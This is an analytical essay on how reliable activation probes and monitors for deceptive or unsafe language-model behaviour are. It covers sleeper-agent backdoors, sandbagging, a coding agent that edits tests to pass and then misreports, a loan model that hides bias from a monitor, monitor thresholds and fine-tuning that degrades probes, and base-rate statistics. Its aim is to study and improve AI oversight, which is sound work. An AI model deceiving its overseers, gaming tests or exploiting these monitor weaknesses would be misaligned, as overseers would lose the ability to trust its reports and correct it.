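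They then checked whether this result was misleading. The same method found no separation in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training, which is reassuring. But questions with an obvious answer and no connection to danger worked nearly as well (up to 98.7%), and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The training had evidently made the trigger so prominent inside the model that many directions detected it. In the middle layers, the direction along which activations for coding prompts varied most roughly tracked whether the trigger was present.

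Anthropic's researchers warn that this prominence may be an artefact of how they implanted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive on its own may have nothing like it. They also knew what they had implanted, unlike the investigators in a blind audit. A high AUROC on such a model is therefore stronger evidence that the implanted behaviour is easy to detect than that the probe is good.

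### From one kind of deception to another

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe for Gemma on ten datasets of answers that Gemma itself had written. The average AUROC was 0.689. The best result was 0.984, on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie. The probe scored 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, which is close to chance. It scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they know, so honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones in about 63% of pairs.

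These results are far below those for Llama, but the two studies used different models and datasets, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to each. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on four-fifths of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Gemma's activations therefore differed between the two kinds of answer within each dataset, though perhaps because of some incidental difference in wording. The standard probe had learned a direction that often missed this difference.

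To find out what matters, they trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to use | 0.6% | 0.3% |

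They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive and not the subject of the deception. However, the percentages depend on how widely they varied each choice. They tried only three layers for Gemma, and a wider range might have made the layer matter more. The result also fits a less favourable explanation, that the probe learns to recognise the role the instructions give the model.

Because the instructions matter so much, Natarajan and colleagues wrote separate instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, white lies, concealment and forgery. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797. The single probe that did best on held-out samples from three of the datasets reached 0.721 across all ten.

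The 0.797 is somewhat inflated because they picked each winning probe after seeing its results. In a fairer check, they chose the winner on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also instructed Gemma to commit each type of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the top three for only eight. It clearly helps to know what kind of deception to expect, but an evaluator worried about unforeseen conduct doesn't know this. Even the best probe for the difficult part of MASK reached only 0.697.

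A probe can also transfer well to new subjects without detecting lying itself. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for a small Qwen model learned from lies about one subject, such as geography, and recognised lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game.

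There has been some progress on transfer. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) trains probes on activations reduced to the main directions along which a model's roles differ. These probes transferred better between datasets than probes trained on all the activations, plausibly because they had fewer accidental cues to learn from.

The term "deception probe" covers several different instruments. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, all linear, and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. One was trained on true and false statements about cities and translations, another on the model's reaction to being asked whether it had just lied, and a third on almost 130,000 truthful and dishonest chat responses. Some probes that their developers present as deception detectors are really lie detectors, so two "deception scores"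 for the same model may not measure the same thing.

### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Companies are interested in probes largely because they take little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that a probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, whereas the usual alternative is to have a second language model read the full text. The proposals it describes are for catching misuse by users, which is probably easier to detect than deception by the model, since a person can often tell from a request that it is harmful.

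A monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested several such thresholds, including one for a probe on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent faced prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads. Gao ran each case ten times, and the probe scored each attempt before the agent could act on the hidden instructions. The probe's AUROC across individual attempts was 0.922. With a threshold meant to raise false alarms in no more than 5% of cases, however, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions at least once.

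Both numbers can be true because they measure different things. If each safe attempt has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm and the attempts are independent, ten of them will set off at least one alarm in about 40% of cases (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To get that down to 5%, the threshold has to be higher than the scores of almost all safe attempts, and few unsafe attempts score that high either. A handful of safe cases with extreme scores hardly changes the AUROC, but they determine the threshold.

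Two monitors also raised more false alarms than intended. Their thresholds were set for a 10% false alarm rate, but they raised false alarms in 14 (19%) and 15 (20%) of the 75 test cases with safe attempts. Gao calculates that 14 or more would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold. All the cases came from one benchmark and the model hadn't changed, so a shift in the mix of cases can be enough to make the false alarm rate miss its target. Gao had planned to require 40 unsafe cases before drawing firm conclusions and had only 38, so this result is more a warning than a precise estimate.

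At the 10% setting, a monitor that used only what an outside observer could see caught 22 of the 38 unsafe cases, and adding activations did not change that number. But on two other benchmarks, adding activations raised the share caught at the 5% setting, by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests and by 11 for predicting refusals.

Setting a trustworthy threshold also requires many independent safe cases. If 5% of safe cases score above some threshold, the chance that 59 independent safe cases all fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So an evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 safe cases, and repeated attempts at the same case don't count as separate cases. In another test, Gao had 23 independent cases and declined to set a threshold.

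### Who decides what counts as deception?

All these error rates depend on the answers having been labelled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack the examples they need to label *strategic* deception correctly. In this kind of deception, a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also worked on the Llama probe.

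Strategy can be difficult to tell from reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, but an opossum that plays dead presumably deceives predators without thinking about what they believe. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have a plan, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One test could be whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

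The same ambiguity affects the sleeper agents and a model trained to summarise loan applications. The loan model's training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. This could be a plan to conceal the bias or just a habit of phrasing. If it was a habit, a detector of strategic deception should not flag it, so nobody can score the detector on this case until someone establishes which it was.

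Role-play causes a similar problem. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and described its own rigid posture and racing pulse. MASK's rule would label the answer dishonest, but it reads more like fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most of the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers acknowledge that this yes-or-no question may have been leading, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of each prompt most probably had. For the MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. However, a model may not register that a scene is artificial until it is asked.

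The insider-trading test in the Llama results has the model play a trading bot called Alpha, so the probe may have detected role-played rather than strategic deception. If 90 of 100 test answers labelled deceptive are role-play and ten are strategic, a probe that flags only the 90 role-played answers will still appear to catch 90% of deception.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues say a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to predict its behaviour. They told Gemini, in its standing instructions, that it was Qwen. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this identity, whereas it dropped its MASK characters almost every time it was told to stop role-playing. It was also easier to talk out of being Qwen when it had been told to *pretend* to be Qwen. They think the plain instruction had changed the model's belief,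 in which case its later claims to be Qwen were honest mistakes, and a researcher who labelled them as lies would be wrong.

An animal's beliefs are easier to infer than a language model's. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so its actions reveal something about what it believes. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and in a chat there may be no action to compare with its words.

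### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems and found none of them sufficient.

A researcher could look for lies instead of deceptive intent. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. Such lies are easier to produce in large numbers than examples of deceptive intent, and an evaluator could question a model after a test and run a lie detector on its replies. But labelling a statement as a lie still requires knowing what the model believes, and it is unclear whether lines in a role-play count. A lie detector would also miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements.

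The model's written reasoning can also supply labels. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is hard to dispute. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. However, this method would label any unwritten deception "honest", and a probe trained on these labels might only learn to recognise written talk of deceiving. Future models may also do more of their reasoning without words.

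Another option, about which Smith and colleagues were initially hopeful, is to build *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. A developer can train a model on invented documents that all treat some false claim as fact, then train it to deny the claim. But the training doesn't always instil the belief, especially an implausible one. Checking whether it did requires the same investigation as with any other model, and is even harder if the model has learned to hide the belief. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect more than what a model states. For example, a model trained to believe that its user is a woman may give different advice even if it won't reveal the belief.

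Researchers could instead study deception as it arises in agents, whose actions can contradict their words. If a coding agent edits a test to make it pass and then reports that the program works, researchers have more evidence than two conflicting sentences in a chat would give them. But natural cases are messy, and many probably involve learned habits.

The remaining option is to train the probe on simple deception and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody could currently show that this had worked, though they don't claim that it will fail. A developer is unlikely to halt a release because of a detector with no track record on the kind of deception in question.

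Later work by Natarajan and colleagues partly answers this by showing that probes can be matched to types of deception chosen in advance. But its examples came from telling Gemma to deceive, so the doubt about role-play remains. A more practical response, which Smith and colleagues partly endorse, is to specify the behaviour and ignore the motive. A bank, for example, has good reason to catch a biased loan summary whether or not the model planned it. This is sensible for monitoring known faults, but it doesn't address models that behave well whenever they can tell they are being tested, which is the case that makes internal signals most attractive.

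Even perfect labels would not guarantee a working probe, because different deceptions must also have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to unmask an attack by another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any component that represents "discovered attack". A probe for deception could likewise fail because nothing in the model represents deception.

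### When the model changes

A probe is fitted to the model as it was when the probe was trained. Duan (2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*) trained probes on a Gemma model and a Qwen model, froze the probes, and then updated the models. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Others used LoRA adapters to fine-tune the models on general instructions, refusals or the removal of private information.

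Quantisation lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of the measurements, compared with 43% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 54% when Duan fine-tuned a quantised model. After fine-tuning, about 14% of the measurements were below 0.70, which Duan counts as failure. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on only 256 examples lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points, but quantisation alone caused no comparable drop.

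The damage in Duan's experiment depended heavily on what the probe was for. The table covers all the updates together:

| What the probe detects | Typical AUROC before | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

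None of these probes was for deception, and the 2,520 measurements come from only two models, so the percentages may not apply to deception probes or other models. The cause of the lost accuracy probably does apply to them. Fine-tuning had moved the information to a somewhat different direction, so the old probes' weights no longer matched it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost accuracy.

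A fixed threshold can fail even if the scores still rank answers in the same order. Suppose honest answers have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which about 1% of them exceed. If an update raises every score by 1, honest and deceptive alike, the AUROC stays the same but the false positive rate rises to about 9%.

A signal may also stop tracking the behaviour it used to indicate if developers use it as a training target, whether or not they intend this effect.

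Ordinary staleness looks fixable. In a targeted test, Duan repaired all 111 stale probes that needed it by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labelled examples. However, an evaluator would still need labelled examples to confirm that a repair had worked. These are easy to find for private information, but Smith and colleagues say they are missing for strategic deception.

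## What does an alarm mean when unsafe behaviour is rare?

A signal's true positive rate is how often it raises an alarm on unsafe responses, and its false positive rate is how often it raises one on safe responses. A person reviewing an alarm needs to know how likely it is that the response is unsafe, which also depends on how common unsafe responses are. If they are rare enough, most alarms will be false, even with a very good signal.

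### A million responses

Consider a signal with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, roughly what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for their deception probe. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 1,000 are unsafe. The signal flags 950 of the unsafe ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 safe ones, which adds 9,990 alarms. The reviewer receives 10,940 alarms in total, and only 950 of them, or 8.7%, point to unsafe responses. This percentage is the *positive predictive value*. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, always with a million responses:

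| Base rate | Unsafe and flagged | Safe but flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of correct alarms falls a thousandfold, while the number of false alarms hardly changes because at least 90% of the responses are safe in every row.

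Bayes' rule gives the same results without the counts. If b is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

positive predictive value = TPR × b / [TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)]

The probability that a flagged response is unsafe is the share of all responses that are both unsafe and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged. If 1 in 1,000 responses is unsafe, this is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or 0.087.

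The rule is even shorter in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × TPR / FPR

Here the signal's *likelihood ratio*, TPR / FPR, is 95, so a flag turns odds of 1 to 999 into 95 to 999. This ratio is the same in every row of the table, and only the starting odds change.

Most people find counts easier. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a 2025 trial, medical and psychology students got 36% of answers right when the problem used counts and 22% when it used odds and likelihood ratios. Even with counts, nearly two-thirds of the answers were wrong, so a developer who reports only the two error rates can expect many readers to misjudge what an alarm means.

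The base rate has just as large an effect with real prediction tools. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), a review of many studies, found likelihood ratios of about 6 to 10. In the general population, where 0.01% of people die by suicide within a year, between 0.06% and 0.10% of those flagged by such a tool would do so. Among people leaving hospital after treatment for self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year, and between 53% and 66% of those flagged would do so.

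### An old mistake in clinics and computer rooms

Psychologists faced the same problem when classifying patients. Meehl and Rosen (1955) discussed the tests clinicians used for this in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed that colleagues tended to confuse how often patients with a condition show a sign with how often people who show the sign have the condition. For the signal above, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the first rate is 95% and the second is 8.7%.

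Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. They complained that studies "virtually never reported" base rates, so readers could rarely tell whether a test met this standard. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes’ Rule for Clinicians*, later wrote out the algebra they had only alluded to.

The signal fails their standard at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Calling every response safe produces 1,000 mistakes in a million responses. Calling only the flagged responses unsafe produces 10,040, because it avoids 950 of those mistakes but adds 9,990 false alarms. The signal reduces the number of mistakes only when more than about 1 response in 96 is unsafe. But this comparison gives a missed unsafe response the same weight as a false alarm, which few developers would do.

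*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the argument to software that watches for break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attacks, each affecting about ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 are part of an attack. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, a detector that caught 70% of attacks would have 58% of its alarms be real.

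Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a detector far more than its ability to recognise attacks. The signal for unsafe responses has the same weakness. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, increasing its true positive rate from 95% to 100% would raise the positive predictive value from 8.7% to only 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%.

A developer can lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, but the signal will miss more unsafe responses. If the scores of safe and unsafe responses follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold from a false positive rate of 1% to 0.1% lowers the true positive rate from 95% to about 81%. The positive predictive value rises to 45%, which is worthwhile for a reviewer with little time, but missed unsafe responses rise from 50 to about 190.

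The false positive rate must also be measured on realistic safe cases. Axelsson criticised a large test sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA because most of its network traffic was simulated background activity. When the testers introduced unfamiliar attacks, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not increase. He suspected that false alarms stayed level because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic. The deception probe's 1% false positive rate similarly comes from ordinary chat. If the rate were 20%, as the earlier rough calculation suggested for honest answers to difficult prompts, the positive predictive value at a base rate of 1 in 100 would be 4.6% instead of 49%.

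### Why the AUROC stays high

The AUROC does not measure any of this, because it always compares one random unsafe response with one random safe response, however rare unsafe responses are in actual use.

If the signal outputs only "flag" or "no flag", it flags the unsafe response but not the safe one in 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05%, of pairs. Both responses get the same result in another 5.9% of pairs, and counting those as half gives an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC is the same in all four rows of the first table, although 91% of alarms are correct in the top row and less than 1% are correct in the bottom row.

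The AUROC also averages over every threshold, including many that would produce too many alarms to be useful. Two signals can have the same AUROC even if one has a much higher true positive rate when the false positive rate is limited to 1 in 10,000. A developer looking for rare unsafe behaviour should compare signals at false positive rates around that level.

The AUROC is still useful for comparing two probes on the same data, because the mix of cases doesn't affect it. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia*, a study of 13,806 discharged patients, reports both the AUROC and predictive values, and suggests that it may be a strength of predictive values that they depend on the base rate. Someone deciding what to do about a flagged patient needs a number that reflects how common violence is.

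### Unsafe acts and unsafe models

"Base rate" can mean the share of one model's responses that are unsafe or the share of models that are unsafe. A single overall figure can hide a large difference between these two shares.

Suppose that 100 models each give 10,000 responses. One of them acts unsafely in 10% of its responses and the other 99 never do. Of the million responses, 1,000 are unsafe, so the signal has the same overall positive predictive value as before, 8.7%. But a flag on the unsafe model is correct 91% of the time (950 correct flags and 90 false ones), while every flag on the other models is false. An evaluator who applied the overall figure to every model would trust flags on the unsafe model far too little and flags on the other 99 too much.

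To identify the unsafe model, the evaluator could use a screen that gives one verdict per model, such as the 14-model scan in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*. The scan flagged six of the eight models that complied with at least three-quarters of the harmful requests, and none of the six safer ones. In this sample, its true positive rate was 75% and its false positive rate was 0%.

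Taken literally, a false positive rate of 0% means that every flag is correct, whatever the base rate. But six safe models are far too few to establish that. If the real rate were p, the chance of no false alarms among six independent models would be (1 − p)⁶. This falls to 5% when p is 39%, so the data can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a false positive rate as high as 39%. The next table shows what a flag would mean for various rates:

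| Real false positive rate | Chance of no false alarms in six safe models | Flagged models that are unsafe, if 1 in 100 is unsafe | The same, if half are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 94% | 43% | 99% |
| 5% | 74% | 13% | 94% |
| 10% | 53% | 7% | 88% |
| 39% | 5% | 1.9% | 66% |

If half of all models are unsafe, the flag is informative in every row. If only 1 in 100 is unsafe, a flagged model's chance of being unsafe could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. Six out of eight is compatible with any true positive rate from about 35% to 97%, and using the bottom of that range would bring the lower limit below 1%.

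To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 1%, an evaluator would need to test 299 safe models and get no false alarms. The models would also have to be reasonably independent, which rules out using 299 fine-tunes of one parent. Evaluators can produce thousands of safe responses, but collecting 299 unrelated safe models could be impossible.

The zero also depends on a threshold that Messenger chose using these same models. Because his single measurements of separation tend to be too high, he recommends reporting the lower end of each model's 95% interval. Applying the same threshold of 3.5 to those lower ends flags all eight unsafe models, including the two that the original rule missed, but also four of the six safer ones. At that false positive rate of 67%, if 1 in 100 models were unsafe, only about 1.5% of flagged models would be unsafe.

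### What a pass is worth

The meaning of a pass also depends on how common unsafe models are. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 models are unsafe and that the original screen's reported rates are accurate. The screen flags 75 of the unsafe models and misses 25. All 9,900 safe models pass, so 25 of the 9,925 models that pass are unsafe, or 0.25%. If 5,000 of the 10,000 models are unsafe, the screen misses 1,250 of them. All 5,000 safe models pass, so 1,250 of the 6,250 models that pass are unsafe, or 20%.

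A developer could truthfully report that 99.75% of models that pass the screen are safe, but 99% of models in that population are safe before screening. Axelsson noticed this in his intrusion example, where no alarm nearly always meant no attack, however many attacks the detector caught, and even if it was broken and never raised an alarm.

Comparing the risk before and after a pass is more informative. A pass divides the odds that a model is unsafe by four, because the screen misses a quarter of unsafe models and passes every safe one. The risk falls from 1% to 0.25%, or from 50% to 20%. With a false positive rate of 39%, a pass lowers the risk slightly less, to 0.41% or 29%.

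The deception probe does better on individual responses. If 1 response in 1,000 is unsafe, only about 1 in 20,000 of the responses that don't set off an alarm is unsafe. But a model that answers a million prompts will still give about 50 unsafe responses without setting off an alarm, and a person who wants unsafe responses could keep trying until one goes undetected.

### Do many readings from one model help?

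Reading the same response a second time would help if the errors in the two readings were independent. A second flag would then multiply the odds that the response is unsafe by 95 again. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this would raise the chance that it is unsafe from 8.7% to 90%.

But a signal's mistakes are often systematic. If a probe confuses an honest confession of deception with deception, it will probably do so again on the second reading. Suppose that, among the responses flagged by the first reading, the second flags 95% of the unsafe ones and 80% of the safe ones. The second flag then raises the chance that a response is unsafe from 8.7% to only about 10%. Messenger's scan repeated its mistake in this way with DarkIdol, which looked intact at every layer he tried.

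Readings from many *different* responses are more useful. In the example of 100 models, the signal flags about 10.4% of the unsafe model's responses and 1% of the other models' responses. After 100 responses from each model, an evaluator could expect about ten flags from the unsafe model and one from each of the others. The unsafe model would stand out, even though most flags across the group would be false.

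A model that acts unsafely in only 0.1% of its responses is much harder to recognise. A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening estimates such a rate from the flags. Let r be the true rate of unsafe responses. The share of responses with a flag is then

flag rate = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR

and solving for r gives

estimated rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With r = 0.001, the signal flags 1.094% of responses. Subtracting the 1% it would flag if no responses were unsafe leaves 0.094%, and dividing that by 0.94 gives 0.1%, which is r.

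The method works on paper, but it has to find a difference of 0.094 percentage points between two flag rates of about 1%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the number of responses needed is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.00094² ≈ 88,000

A slightly more exact formula gives 90,000 responses. Among 88,000 responses, a perfectly safe model would set off about 880 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 30. The model with 88 unsafe responses would set off about 963. The difference of 83 alarms is 2.8 standard deviations, which is large enough to detect most of the time.

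This also assumes that the evaluator knows the false positive rate exactly. If they believe it is 1% but it is really 1.1% on this model's responses, a safe model will have a flag rate of 1.1%, and the correction will estimate that (0.011 − 0.010) / 0.94, or 0.106%, of its responses are unsafe. This error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate is as large as the unsafe response rate the evaluator is trying to measure, and collecting more responses doesn't remove it. If the real false positive rate is instead 0.9%, the model that is unsafe in 0.1% of its responses gets a slightly negative estimate.

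Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the variance that includes the uncertainty in both error rates:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + TPR(1 − TPR)r²/m + FPR(1 − FPR)(1 − r)²/k] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here F is the flag rate, n is the number of new responses, and m and k are the numbers of known unsafe and known safe responses used to estimate the error rates. When r is small, the r² factor makes the middle term very small, so the precision of the true positive rate hardly matters. Suppose an evaluator has 88,000 new responses but measured the error rates on only 200 unsafe and 1,000 safe ones. The standard error is then 0.34 percentage points, more than three times the rate they are trying to estimate, and nearly 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate.

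Edwards and colleagues illustrate the correction with rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study. Twelve tests, or 5.3%, were positive. In another study, used to estimate the test's accuracy, it detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The correction reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the estimate's variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the other study. One more or one fewer false alarm among them would have changed the estimate by over three percentage points.

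AI evaluators already use this correction when a second language model grades responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes it among methods for estimating a model's failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to choose which labelled examples to collect to narrow the interval. When unsafe behaviour is rare, the variance formula implies that most of these examples should be safe.

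The error rates must also apply to the new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that an evaluator can reuse a grader's error rates for several models only by assuming that the grader makes the same mistakes on each. This assumption is even riskier for a probe, because fine-tuning can shift every score. Here, even a shift of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate is too much.

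Allowing for these uncertainties can erase an apparent finding. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected an automatic scorer's results separately for two test conditions. This reduced the difference between the conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. According to the paper, that is too uncertain to support a headline.

The correction is also unstable when the signal catches few unsafe cases, because the denominator, TPR − FPR, is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught roughly a fifth of the faults in agents handling customers' transactions. If such a judge reports faults in 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. The paper offers this range only as a rough illustration, partly because it measured the judge's accuracy on types of fault,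 not on individual turns of a conversation. In one set of conversations the judge reported no faults, so no correction could recover the true rate.

### When a weak alarm is worth having

An alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten can still save a great deal of work. Suppose a person is paid $2 to read each response and always recognises an unsafe one. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, reading everything costs $2,000 per unsafe response found. Reading only the 10,940 flagged responses, 950 of which are unsafe, costs about $23 per unsafe response found. This misses 5% of the unsafe responses but costs only about 1% as much. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the cost of finding each unsafe response this way rises to about $213, which may still be worth paying if the response could help someone make a weapon.

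The same approach helps an evaluator who only wants to know whether a model *ever* acts unsafely. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe response, they would have to read about 3,000 random responses, but only 33 flagged ones. Reading the flagged responses is also far more efficient than inferring the rate from 88,000 unread ones.

Blocking flagged responses automatically is harder to justify, because each false alarm then inconveniences a user. If 1 in 1,000 responses is unsafe, there are 10.5 false alarms for every correct one, so blocking makes sense only if letting an unsafe response through is at least 10.5 times as bad as blocking a safe one. At 1 in 10,000, it has to be about 105 times as bad.

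The $2 estimate also assumes that reviewers stay attentive. Axelsson cites research on power stations, paper mills and large ships suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. If tired reviewers overlook half of the unsafe responses they read, the cost of finding one doubles to $46. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring the alarms altogether makes the detector useless.

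For a whole model, the choice is usually between releasing it, shelving it and testing it further. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs $100 million, shelving any model costs $10 million, and further tests cost $1 million. The tests find 80% of unsafe models, which the developer then shelves, and never wrongly accuse a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, the expected cost in millions is 100p for releasing it, 10 for shelving it and

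1 + p × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) = 1 + 28p

for testing it. All these costs are invented, but the probabilities come from the 14-model screen with 1 unsafe model in 100:

| Result of the screen | Probability unsafe | Release | Shelve | Test further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.25% | **0.25** | 10 | 1.07 |
| No screen used | 1% | **1.00** | 10 | 1.28 |
| Flag, false positive rate 39% | 1.9% | 1.9 | 10 | **1.5** |
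| Flag, false positive rate 10% | 7% | 7.0 | 10 | **3.0** |
| Flag, false positive rate 1% | 43% | 43 | **10** | 13 |

Bold marks the choice with the lowest loss. Without the screen, the developer would release the model untested. A flag changes that decision even at the highest false positive rate consistent with the data, where a flagged model is still 98% likely to be safe. But a flag justifies shelving the model without further tests only if the false positive rate is very low, and testing the screen on six safe models can't establish that.

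The follow-up test for this screen is quick enough that a developer could run it on every model, not just those the scan flags. Messenger's scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model, and asking the 20 harmful questions takes another two to three minutes. Those questions exposed both models that the scan had missed.

Further tests help less if the unsafe behaviour appears only in conditions that nobody can test. Suppose they find only 10% of such models instead of 80%. Testing then has an expected cost of 1 + 91p, which is never the lowest of the three options, whatever the probability p that the model is unsafe. The developer has to release or shelve the model based on the flag alone, and with these costs shelving is cheaper only if the model is more than 10% likely to be unsafe. If 1 model in 100 is unsafe, a flagged model meets that threshold only if the screen's false positive rate is below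 about 7%.

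## What base rate applies to a new model?

The examples so far assumed that 1 response in 1,000 or 1 model in 100 is unsafe. For a real model, an evaluator has to estimate the base rate, usually from how often similar cases have turned out to be unsafe. But a new model resembles other models in many ways, and different ways of grouping them can give different base rates.

### One model, four groups

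Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the group whose frequency we use as the probability for an individual case. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says the problem arises when we can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification.

Suppose a developer has just finished a model, and a model counts as "unsafe" if it exceeds its authorisation in more than 1% of a standard set of tasks. The new model belongs to all four groups in the table, which uses invented counts. The last column shows the probability that the model is unsafe after a screen has flagged it. The screen flags 75% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 7.5.

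| Group | Unsafe models | Starting probability | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All language models tested | 40 of 400 | 10% | 45% |
| The developer's models | 1 of 20 | 5% | 28% |
| Direct predecessors | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Models trained the same way | 6 of 12 | 50% | 88% |

The signal and the model are the same in every row, but an evaluator who looks at the developer's record would think a flagged model is probably safe, while one who looks at the training method would think it is almost certainly unsafe.

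The third row starts from a probability of zero, which no flag can raise, because 7.5 times zero is still zero. Three safe predecessors don't justify that much confidence. Even if 63% of such models were unsafe, there would be a 5% chance that all three were safe.

The models in the narrowest group resemble the new model most, but a description such as "models from this developer, of this size, trained with this recipe" may fit only the new model, which has no record yet. A wider group gives a more precise frequency, but one that is less relevant to the new model.

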